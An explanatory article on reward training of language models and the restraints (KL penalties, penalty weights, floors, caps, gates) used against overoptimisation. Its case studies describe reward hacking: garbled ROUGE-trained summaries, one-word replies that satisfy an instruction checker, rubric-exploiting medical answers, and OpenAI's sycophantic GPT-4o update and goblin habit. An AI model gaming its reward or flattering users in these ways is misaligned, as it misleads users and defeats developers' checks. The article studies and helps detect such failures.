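# Quality floors, hard constraints and penalty weights in language models trained by reward

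## How reward training works and how it can be held back

Reward training is a late stage in making a language model. A program scores the model's replies, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), used for OpenAI's ChatGPT, in which the score approximates the judgement of people who compared pairs of replies. Developers want accurate, useful and readable replies, but no program measures those qualities directly, so training uses a substitute. A model trained hard enough on the substitute can produce text that scores well but reads badly. Penalty weights, quality floors and hard constraints are ways to prevent this. A penalty weight subtracts a fixed multiple of a second quantity from the score, while a floor or hard constraint sets a level that training must respect, no matter how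 much that lowers the score.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It produces a reply by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities, and the probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of the drawn tokens. The model is therefore a probability distribution π(y|x) over replies y to a prompt x, which is called a policy. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions, such as a robot's next movement. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists what changes when the action is a piece of text. Training starts from a model that is already capable, whereas a robot controller typically starts from random behaviour. The prompts come from a fixed dataset, and a reply doesn't affect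 which prompt comes next. The reply usually gets one score as a whole, so even a summary with one absurd sentence gets a single number.

### Sample, score, compare, update

Suppose the prompt is a news story about a bridge closure, with a request for a two-sentence summary. The algorithm samples four replies from the policy and scores each with the proxy reward, which stands in for the quality people want. Here the proxy reward is the share of words in a human-written summary that also occur in the reply. The algorithm then computes each reply's advantage, which is its score minus the average score expected for the prompt. The four scores average 0.60, so the algorithm subtracts 0.60 from each.

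| Reply | Proxy reward | Advantage | Quality to a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: key words from the story, strung together and repeated | 0.90 | +0.30 | 0.2 |
| B: a clear summary | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.8 |
| C: a very clear summary in fresh wording | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.9 |
| D: a readable summary that misses a point | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.7 |

Last comes the update. Writing θ for the model's adjustable parameters, the change that each reply contributes is

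change in θ ∝ advantage × ∇ log π(y|x)

The gradient term, ∇ log π(y|x), is the direction that moves the parameters to make that reply more likely. The advantage sets the size and sign of the move, so training makes reply A more likely and replies C and D less likely. Lambert explains that subtracting the average makes the update less noisy without changing its expected direction. The update does not depend on the table's last column.

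Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage and in how far they let a single round move the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which takes several update steps on the same batch of samples. For language models, PPO computes the ratio between each token's new probability and its probability under the policy that produced the batch. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than 1 + ε times as likely (ε is typically 0.2), the objective goes flat, which removes the incentive to raise the probability further. The same happens below 1 − ε for a token with a negative advantage. A second network, the value model, predicts the reward still to come at each token and supplies the baseline for the advantage. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score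 of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no restraint on the step. Clipping limits the change in one round but not the total over many, so a token whose probability rose by a fifth in each of 25 rounds would end up about 95 times as likely as it began.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, does without the value model. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt and uses their average as the baseline, as in the table, and then also divides by the spread of the scores. The formula in *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) is

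advantage of reply i = (reward of reply i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If every reply in the group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the reward from that group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) makes this point about problems that all or none of the samples solve. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also removes the size of a lead. If fifteen replies out of sixteen tie and one scores higher, the leader's advantage is about +3.9 whether it leads by 0.5 or by 0.005. Lambert describes the resulting bias towards prompts whose scores barely vary, and a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. The examples below also leave it out, which changes the size of the advantages but not their sign.

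### Where the score comes from

The oldest kind of proxy reward for text is word overlap, which counts the words or short phrases that a reply shares with a human-written text. It takes little computation and gives the same score each time. But the score depends little on whether the sentences are true or coherent, and a good paraphrase such as reply C gets a lower score because its words differ.

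Rule checkers are programs that verify one definite property of a reply, such as whether the final number in a maths answer is right, whether code passes its tests or whether the reply has the number of paragraphs the user requested. They can be almost perfectly accurate on that property, but they don't score anything else about the reply, including how readable it is.

A reward model is a neural network that developers fit to human comparisons. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developers adjust the network until its scores r₁ and r₂ predict the choices through the Bradley–Terry formula:

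probability that people prefer reply 1 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A reply that scores one point higher than another has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead raises the chance to 95 per cent. These predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every reply to a prompt would not change them. The score therefore has no natural zero, which complicates setting a floor or a cap at an absolute level. Lambert names several sources of error: the network may be unable to represent people's preferences, it may overfit the comparisons it has, and the choices of paid labellers in a controlled setting may differ from what later users want.

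Developers can also use a language model as a judge, with written instructions on what to grade. A judge can grade things that no word count or rule could express, and it costs far less than human graders. However, Lambert reports that strong models such as GPT-4 tend to favour longer answers and answers that resemble their own output.

Such flaws do limited damage when the score only grades finished work, because the replies that a flaw overrates may be rare. Training can make them common. Suppose one reply in a thousand contains something the score overrates. That reply gets a positive advantage, which makes similar replies more likely. The next round then samples more of them, and some contain more of the overrated feature and score higher still. The update rule uses only the score, not the reason for it. Meanwhile, the policy moves away from the kind of text on which anyone checked the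 score. According to Lambert, OpenAI fitted the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons for 33,000 prompts and then ran reward training on 31,000. The comparisons were made before reward training, so they could not cover the replies that training later made more likely.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. In 2016, an OpenAI agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners collected points by circling through three targets and never finished the race. Lambert gives the example of a language model that repeats rare tokens because a quirk in the reward model gives them high scores. Overoptimisation means training past the point where a higher proxy reward goes with lower true quality. Unlike an overfitted model, which does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, an overoptimised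 model also scores highly on new prompts. The problem is what the score measures. The model's output can be repetitive, garbled or full of special characters, or it can drift between languages. Often it is just long, confident and empty, which is harder to detect.

Lambert calls overoptimisation "fundamental and unavoidable" in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model. That seems right if training continues without limit, but how soon the damage appears depends partly on what holds the policy back.

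### The KL penalty

The most common restraint keeps the policy close to the reference model, which is the model as it was before reward training. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL: the average, over replies that the policy produces, of log(π(y|x) / ref(y|x)), where ref(y|x) is the reply's probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows large when the policy often produces replies that the reference model would hardly ever produce. Training then maximises

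mean reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The number β sets how many points of reward are subtracted for each unit of KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the less freely it can change to raise its score.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both terms are averages over the policy's replies, so they combine into the average of r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/ref(y|x)). Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reply's reference probability by exp(r(x,y)/β) and dividing by whatever constant Z(x) makes the results sum to one. In terms of this new distribution the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL between the policy and the new distribution. The first part does not depend on the policy, and a KL is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are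 identical. The best policy is therefore the new distribution itself:

best policy(y|x) = ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The odds of the higher-scoring of two replies grow exponentially with its lead in reward. A lead of β points multiplies them by about 2.7, and a lead of 2β by 7.4. A low reference probability therefore keeps a bad reply rare only if its reward lead is small enough relative to β. In the bridge example, suppose the reference model gives the garbled reply A a probability of 1 per cent and the three readable replies 33 per cent each. The best policy then produces A 1.5 per cent of the time with β = 1, 29 per cent with β = 0.1, and 91 per cent with β = 0.05.

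In practice, training algorithms don't compute the KL over all possible replies. They estimate it from the difference between the sampled tokens' log-probabilities under the two models. PPO-style training usually subtracts this estimate from the reward, while GRPO puts it in the objective as a separate term. On the first update, the policy and the reference model are the same, so the penalty is zero for every reply, including A, and it takes effect only as the policy changes. It penalizes an improvement as much as an equally large deterioration, and it does not penalize bad habits that the reference model already had. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models, which are trained largely on rule checkers, have turned the KL penalty off.

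### Four restraints on one prompt

The other restraints act on the score or on the quality of the replies. Let q(x,y) be a measure of quality between 0 and 1, such as the values in the last column of the bridge table.

A penalty weight λ is a fixed exchange rate between the reward and a second quantity, a cost c(x,y). Training maximises the mean of

r(x,y) − λ × c(x,y)

The KL penalty has this form, with drift as the cost. If the cost is instead the shortfall in quality, 1 − q, reply A has a cost of 0.8 and reply B a cost of 0.2. At λ = 0.25, reply A still scores highest, with 0.70 against 0.55 for reply B, and training still makes it more likely. Its advantage turns negative only when λ exceeds two thirds. At λ = 1, reply A's score falls to 0.10, the same as that of reply D, the readable summary that misses a point.

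A quality floor on the average leaves the reward alone and restricts which policies are acceptable:

maximise mean r(x,y), subject to mean q(x,y) ≥ q_min

This constraint applies to the average, so individual replies may fall below the floor as long as the mean does not. The four sampled replies have a mean quality of 0.65, which meets a floor of 0.6, so reply A keeps its full advantage of +0.30. Training can keep raising A's share until the mean quality falls to the floor. If these four were the only possible replies, the highest-scoring policy that meets the floor would produce the garbled summary a third of the time and reply B the rest.

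Schulman and colleagues discuss both forms for a different quantity, how far a policy drifts from its previous version within one update. The theory behind PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimisation, suggested a penalty, but the method limits the average drift instead because it is hard to choose a single weight that works across problems, or even throughout one training run. They also tried a penalty whose weight doubles when drift exceeds one and a half times a target and halves when drift drops below two thirds of it. On the robotics tasks, the best fixed weight scored 0.72 and the best self-adjusting one 0.74. The gap is small, and results from robotics may not carry over to language models. Whether some fixed weight can always produce the same result as a given floor is a separate mathematical question.

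A reward cap is a level above which the proxy reward no longer counts. Applied to single replies, it replaces the score by

min(r(x,y), r_cap)

With a cap of 0.60, reply A only ties with reply B, the clear summary, but it still scores above the group's new average of 0.525, so training still makes it more likely. Developers set the cap using a belief about where the score stops being informative, without any measure of quality. When combined with a KL penalty, the cap also limits how far training can shift the odds between two replies. If rewards run from zero to r_cap, training to the exact solution can multiply those odds by at most exp(r_cap/β), whatever flaws the score has. Developers can instead cap the mean reward, which makes the cap another average constraint.

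A gate is a pass or fail test on each single reply, and a high score cannot make up for a failure. With a threshold t, training uses

r(x,y) if q(x,y) ≥ t, and r_fail otherwise

where r_fail is no higher than the lowest score that a passing reply can get. With t = 0.5 and r_fail = 0, reply A drops to zero, and it would drop to zero just the same with a perfect proxy score. The advantages of all four replies, rounded to two decimals, are as follows.

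| Restraint | A (garbled) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.30 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Penalty weight, λ = 0.25 | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.04 | −0.19 |
| Penalty weight, λ = 1 | −0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Average floor of 0.6, currently met | +0.30 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Reward cap of 0.60 | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.03 | −0.13 |
| Gate at quality 0.5 | −0.38 | +0.23 | +0.13 | +0.03 |

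The gate also affects reply D, a mediocre summary that training would otherwise have discouraged. Scoring the garbled reply A at zero lowers the group's average to 0.375, so D now gets a slight push upwards. The other way to build a gate is to leave failing replies out of the update altogether. This would avoid rewarding D, but nothing would push A down.

All of these numbers were calculated with the quality column, q, taken as given. In a real training run, developers have to estimate q, usually with another reward model or judge. If a penalty, floor or gate relies on that estimate, training can exploit its errors just as it can exploit errors in the original reward. For example, a gate that tests only for readability would pass a fluent summary that names the wrong bridge as closed.

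## Rewards that measure only part of the task: ROUGE summaries and instruction checkers

The garbled bridge summary was made up, but researchers at Salesforce obtained real garbled summaries. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a neural network to summarise news articles, with a word-overlap score called ROUGE as the reward. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with the human-written one, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, gaps allowed.

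They trained the network in three ways. Likelihood training, the standard method, adjusts the network to give a high probability to each next word of the human summary. Reward training starts from the resulting network and samples one summary per article. It also generates a baseline summary by picking the most probable word at every step. If the sampled summary has a higher ROUGE-L score than the baseline, the update makes it more likely; if it has a lower score, less likely. Mixed training does both at once and minimises

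γ × reward loss + (1 − γ) × likelihood loss

with γ set to 0.9984. Five people then rated the summaries of each of 100 test articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which method had produced which.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

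Reward training gave the highest ROUGE-L score, which was its target, and by far the worst readability. The most common fault was short, cut-off sentences towards the end. One summary, of a story about the racing driver Jenson Button, finished with "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." Its ROUGE-1 score was 50.00, while the likelihood-trained network's summary of the same story scored 41.58. It scored well because it shared many words with the human summary, which said that Lewis Hamilton had out-qualified and finished ahead of his team-mate Nico Rosberg. The reward-trained summary has "Button has out-qualified" and "Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg", which match most of those words but credit the wrong driver. ROUGE does not deduct points for that error or for sentences that break off.

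All the networks wrote their test summaries under a hard rule against repetition, which set to zero the probability of any word that would complete a three-word sequence already in the summary. The rule didn't prevent sentence fragments. Switching the reward to ROUGE-2, another overlap score, didn't help either. Those summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often ended abruptly.

### Why the mixture read better

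Paulus and colleagues hypothesize that the likelihood loss improved readability because it trains the network as a language model. If the network assigns a high probability to a full stop after "Lewis Hamilton has", it assigns a low probability to the word the human writer used there. This raises the likelihood loss, but ROUGE has no term that penalizes it. The ratings fit this hypothesis, although the 0.28-point lead over likelihood training alone is small for 100 articles.

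The likelihood loss acts here as a penalty with a fixed weight. It resembles the KL penalty, but it pulls the network towards human-written summaries instead of an earlier version of itself. Its weight of 0.0016, against 0.9984 for the reward loss, understates its influence, because γ also corrects for the different sizes of the two losses. The reward loss multiplies each update by the sampled summary's lead in ROUGE over the baseline. If that lead is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward update's coefficient is about 31 times the likelihood update's, compared with 624 times for the weights alone. The likelihood updates also always pull towards human text, while the reward updates change direction from sample to sample.

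The mixture scored 2.18 points lower on ROUGE-L than reward training alone, which seems a small loss. Paulus and colleagues report ratings for only one value of γ, so it is hard to tell how much the result depended on luck or tuning. The mixture also did not make the summaries true. Its version of the racing story contains the fluent but mistaken sentence "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain."

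Other summarisation researchers also treated poor readability as a risk of training on reward alone. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) used a mixed loss in all its reward-training experiments to keep the summaries readable. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left a reward-only model's ROUGE scores out of its comparison because that model's summaries were hard to read.

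### An instruction checker that accepts "China"

Rule checkers can fail in the same way. IFTrain, a public training set for instruction following, adds constraints on form, such as a word limit or a required heading, to ordinary user requests. Its checker gives a reply 1.0 if it meets every constraint and 1/256 otherwise. The score does not depend on whether the reply does what the user asked.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on IFTrain. Every ten steps they sampled 200 replies to prompts outside the training set. The median reply fell from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180, when the reward had reached its maximum, and to 18 by step 390. Replies that had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 made up 28.5 per cent of the sample at step 180 (the match with the median length is a coincidence) and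 38 per cent at step 390.

One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the Chinese revolution of 1911–12, with no word used more than four times. The model replied only "China" and scored 1.0. Another prompt asked how many solutions an equation has and required quotation marks nested at least three deep. The model answered with a string of quotation marks and ascending numbers that ran to 427. Goldstein and colleagues also found empty section headings and long repetitions of a single phrase in outputs from late in training.

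Replies drift towards being short because a longer text has more chances to break a limit on repeated words, and one breach loses almost the whole reward. If each sentence has a 5 per cent chance of breaking some constraint, a ten-sentence reply passes 60 per cent of the time and a one-sentence reply 95 per cent of the time, so short replies get positive advantages on average. The checker is built as a gate, but it is also the entire reward, and it tests nothing that a reader of the history chapter would care about.

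The usual benchmarks did not reveal the problem. At step 180 the model's score had risen from 0.712 to 0.764 on IFEval and from 0.270 to 0.430 on IFBench, both of which check the same kind of constraint as IFTrain. On AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which grade more broadly, it had fallen by only 1.8 and 0.8 points. Those drops alone would hardly have suggested that the median reply had lost three quarters of its length. IFTrain's designers had noticed some degradation and added a reward model to grade replies that pass the checker. Goldstein and colleagues describe a reward based on the checker alone, so their run doesn't test that fix.

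### What kept the replies long

Goldstein and colleagues built an alternative training set, LIFT-Train, that asks for a document on a given topic. Most of its tasks include an outline, and each constraint applies to only one section. In a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships, for example, the history section must describe the tournament's origins, discuss its significance, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. A program checks the language and counts the uses of "tournament", and a language-model judge decides whether the section covers the origins and significance. Headings and the presence of a paragraph in each section make up 10 per cent of the score, and the average over all other constraints makes up the remaining 90 per cent.

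With this reward, the same model's median reply stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no sampled reply was both very short and high-scoring. A one-word reply cannot describe the origins of a tournament, so shortening the reply now lowers the reward.

Goldstein and colleagues credit the content requirements for this, not the scoping. They also trained a model on a version without outlines, in which every constraint applied to the whole reply, and its replies did not shrink either. Scoping mainly improved the judge, though the judge remained lenient. In a set of 305 texts labelled by people, 78 failed their content requirement. The judge wrongly passed 68 of those 78 when it had to search the whole document, and 45 when it got only the relevant passage.

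The comparison leaves some doubt about the cause. LIFT-Train's prompts ask for documents, whereas IFTrain's come from ordinary chat, so part of the difference in length existed from the start. LIFT-Train also gives partial credit, as does the version without outlines, while IFTrain's scoring is all or nothing. A run with all-or-nothing scoring and content requirements would separate the two explanations. Goldstein and colleagues also write that a perfectly formatted reply without meaningful content scores close to zero, but their formula doesn't support this. Two of the four constraints on the ice hockey section concern content, so text that met only the other two would still get half the credit for that section.

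### Rubrics cover more, but not everything

A rubric is a list of written criteria that a language-model judge applies to a reply. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a smaller open model, to write short fiction. In their baseline run, the judge gave each story a single score from 0 to 1 against a fixed rubric. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against its starting version, judged by another model, levelled off early at around 55 to 65 per cent.

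The stories also became more alike. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell to 73 per cent of its initial value. Motwani and colleagues report more repeated phrases and, in some stories, stray non-English tokens. To isolate the effect of a partial score, they also trained each of several models on a single criterion, such as plot coherence or character development. The stories kept improving on that criterion through 200 steps, but their overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined.

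Their remedy changes the target before the decline begins. The judge compares pairs of stories on one criterion at a time, and training adds a new criterion every 100 steps, with the newest carrying half the weight. Entropy stayed at 93 per cent of its initial value, and the win rate rose to 73.9 per cent, compared with 57.5 per cent for the fixed rubric. Three professional annotators preferred the new stories to the starting model's stories 70.5 per cent of the time. Adding a KL penalty to this method cut the win rate to 50.5 per cent, no better than the model before training.

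*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines whether reward hacking comes from the judge or the rubric. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same replies, but its grades did not affect training.

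At regular checkpoints, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and computed the share that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. The judges repeatedly passed criteria with two requirements when the reply met only one, inferred claims the reply never made, and accepted a mention of the topic in place of the exact point. The weak judge made about seven times as many such errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both.

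In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4 per cent when it judged without the rubric. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

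The rubrics are the likely explanation. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2 per cent of the weight went to criteria that reward a reply for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a piece of formatting. Only 8.6 per cent went to criteria about correctness or about what to leave out. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the replies met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Replies grew longer and made more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They did not train on a rebalanced rubric, ran each configuration only once and relied on models for the final verdict too. But the reversal between 85.8 and 78.4 per cent is hard to attribute to the judges, because the same three models gave both verdicts.

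### Sorting the failures by what the score left out

| Reward | What it left out | Typical output |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE overlap | Whether sentences are whole and true | Key words in fragments, some credited to the wrong person |
| IFTrain checker | The user's request | One-word replies, strings of numbers, empty headings |
| Medical rubric | Most errors, irrelevance and excess length | Long, complete-looking answers with more false claims |
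| Fixed story rubric | Probably variety of wording | Repeated phrases, stray foreign tokens |

The story rubric is the least certain example, because Motwani and colleagues attribute the repetition to falling entropy rather than a missing criterion. In the other cases, what the reward left out largely predicts the output, including its length. Replies shrank with IFTrain because extra words could break many of its constraints, and grew with the medical rubrics because extra words mostly earned credit. A minimum length would have exposed the IFTrain failure, but a model could meet it by padding, and it would not have improved the medical answers.

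### Alarms from measures outside the reward

In each of these cases the reward kept rising or stayed at its maximum, and researchers found the damage by measuring something else. *SAGA* (Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues, 2026) makes such measurement a routine check. It trains language models to write more grammatical Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian, with a reward based mainly on a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Because a model could learn to write text that parses well but reads badly, *SAGA* tests every trained model on 200 prompts outside the training set and flags it if it triggers any of three alarms.

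| Alarm | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Parser gap | Share of sentences that the reward parser accepts, minus a quality score from Stanza, a parser with no part in the reward | Above 0.20 |
| Lexical collapse | Fall in the share of distinct words within a moving 20-word window, compared with the starting model | More than 0.10 |
| Repetition | Share of four-word sequences in a text that are repeats | Above 0.15 |

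The Danish experiments show why the reward parser's own figures are not enough. SAGA's full reward includes a term for varied vocabulary, and after four rounds of training 99.5 per cent of outputs contained a valid sentence. Without that term the figure was still 98.5 per cent, but the parser gap had grown from 0.10 to 0.22, which set off the alarm, and the model had become much worse at predicting ordinary Danish text. In another variant, Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues replaced the graded parser scores with pass or fail verdicts. The gap reached 0.29 and lexical diversity fell from about 0.90 to 0.66, which set off two alarms.

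The thresholds do not work for every language. Stanza's Icelandic version was trained on historical texts and rates modern Icelandic poorly, so the gap was already 0.465 before any training. For Icelandic, Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues instead flag a model if its success rate rises on the reward parser and falls below the starting model's on Stanza. This rule flagged two methods that sample and score new text throughout training, GRPO and a score-weighted method called sDPO. With sDPO, success on the reward parser rose from 70.4 to 82.7 per cent while success on Stanza fell from 75.8 to 71.8. GRPO's success on Stanza fell by one percentage point, or four texts out of 400, which could easily be chance. SAGA's own second round of Icelandic training also meets the rule when compared with the starting model, with 85.4 per cent on the reward parser and 72.0 on Stanza, but it is not flagged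 in their results.

A second measure has to stay outside the training process to remain useful. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues used Stanza's Icelandic results to choose a training setting and the number of rounds, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Each such choice favours models that happen to do well on Stanza, so Stanza becomes a less independent check. The alarms also cover only grammar and wording. The reply "China" repeats nothing and has perfect lexical diversity, so it would trigger neither the repetition alarm nor the lexical one.

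For rubric rewards, the usual second measure is another judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger model from a different family regrade the policy's replies every 20 steps and tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger model rejects. Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs no outside judge. The policy writes replies with the rubric visible, and they compute how much less probable the same replies are under the policy when the rubric is hidden. This drop in probability shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training reward was highest at or near the end.

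Both checks use the rubric without testing it, so they can detect a lenient judge but not a missing criterion. In the medical run with the strong judge, the difference kept shrinking until the last checkpoint, yet the panel still preferred the starting model's replies when it judged without the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair rubric defects before training.

Testing whether an alarm goes off in time is also hard, because in an ordinary run nobody knows exactly when the hacking started. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in the judge so that they can observe when the policy begins to exploit one. They then compare that moment with the start time that an automatic detector identifies from the training logs.

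## Two incidents at OpenAI: sycophancy in 2025 and goblins in 2026

The failures described so far happened in research projects, but OpenAI has published accounts of two that reached ChatGPT users. In April 2025, an update made the chatbot flatter people and agree with them too readily (sycophancy). From about November 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and other creatures in answers on unrelated subjects. OpenAI traced both habits at least partly to rewards, and most of the evidence for that comes from OpenAI.

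### A new reward that made flattery pay

OpenAI finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025).

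In the shorter post, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the longer one, of 2 May, it wrote that it combines several reward signals in training and considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and consistent with the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI also changed how it used fresher data and what ChatGPT remembers about a user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

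OpenAI published no weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a poor business plan. On the primary signal, a candid reply scores 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. On the thumbs signal, they score 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.4, it shifts the comparison by 0.2 towards flattery, and the candid reply still leads by 0.1. Suppose another change to the training also shifts the comparison by 0.2 towards flattery. Either change alone would leave the candid reply ahead, but together they put the flattering reply ahead by 0.1. Training then makes flattery more likely, although the weight of the primary signal is unchanged.

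Developers therefore need to check a restraint that works through relative weights whenever they add a signal. A floor on candour would not have this weakness, because a new reward does not lower the level that training must meet. But a floor requires a way to measure candour, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

### The decision to release

OpenAI also had other tests. Fixed sets of questions covered maths, coding, chat and personality. Expert testers talked to each new model in what OpenAI called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, which focused mostly on misuse by malicious users, could block a launch. Finally, in an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model while OpenAI compared their clicks, preferences and usage with those of other users.

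The fixed tests generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that people liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weak check on this update. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things, and the update had just added the same kind of click to the reward. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its answers have improved. A short trial also reveals little about the effect of months of flattery.

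A release gate is a pass-or-fail test on a whole model, whereas the gates discussed earlier act on single replies. In April 2025, the release decision worked more like a weighted sum, in which users' approval outweighed testers' doubts. OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good and the evidence is only qualitative. Under that rule, users' approval can no longer make up for a failure. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests and, for some releases, an early trial with volunteers.

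The rule has no stated threshold, so its strictness depends on whoever applies it. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, so it's hard to estimate how often the rule would delay a release needlessly. A release gate also doesn't change the reward. If developers keep retraining until a model passes the sycophancy test, the test stops being an independent check, as happened with Stanza in the SAGA experiments.

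### A reward for playfulness that favoured goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began to investigate the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases did not seem especially alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only months later, after a larger rise with GPT-5.4.

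The goblin mentions clustered in replies to users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality with a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy replies made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many per reply as in other replies.

The prompt accounted for some of this. To find out whether training also contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies that the model had produced for the same task during reward training. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than replies without them. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the scores were. A small difference could have been enough to reinforce the words if OpenAI's algorithm, like GRPO, divides each advantage by the spread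 of the scores.

### Beyond the Nerdy setting

OpenAI applied this reward only to replies written under the Nerdy prompt. But as goblin and gremlin mentions increased in those replies during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. Mentions can increase in both groups and remain heavily concentrated in Nerdy replies. For example, if they tripled from 78 to 234 per 10,000 Nerdy replies and from 1 to 3 per 10,000 others, the Nerdy rate would still be 78 times as high. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from the Nerdy training. It doesn't report a comparison run without the Nerdy reward, which would have tested this directly.

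The habit could plausibly spread in two ways. The same parameters produce every reply, so an update made under one prompt can change the probabilities under another. The habit can also spread through training data, because OpenAI reuses replies written by its models for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. When playful replies with goblins score well, they become more common, some end up among the examples, and the next model learns the habit before its own reward training begins. A KL penalty would not undo this, because the reference model would already have the habit.

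OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were relevant. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

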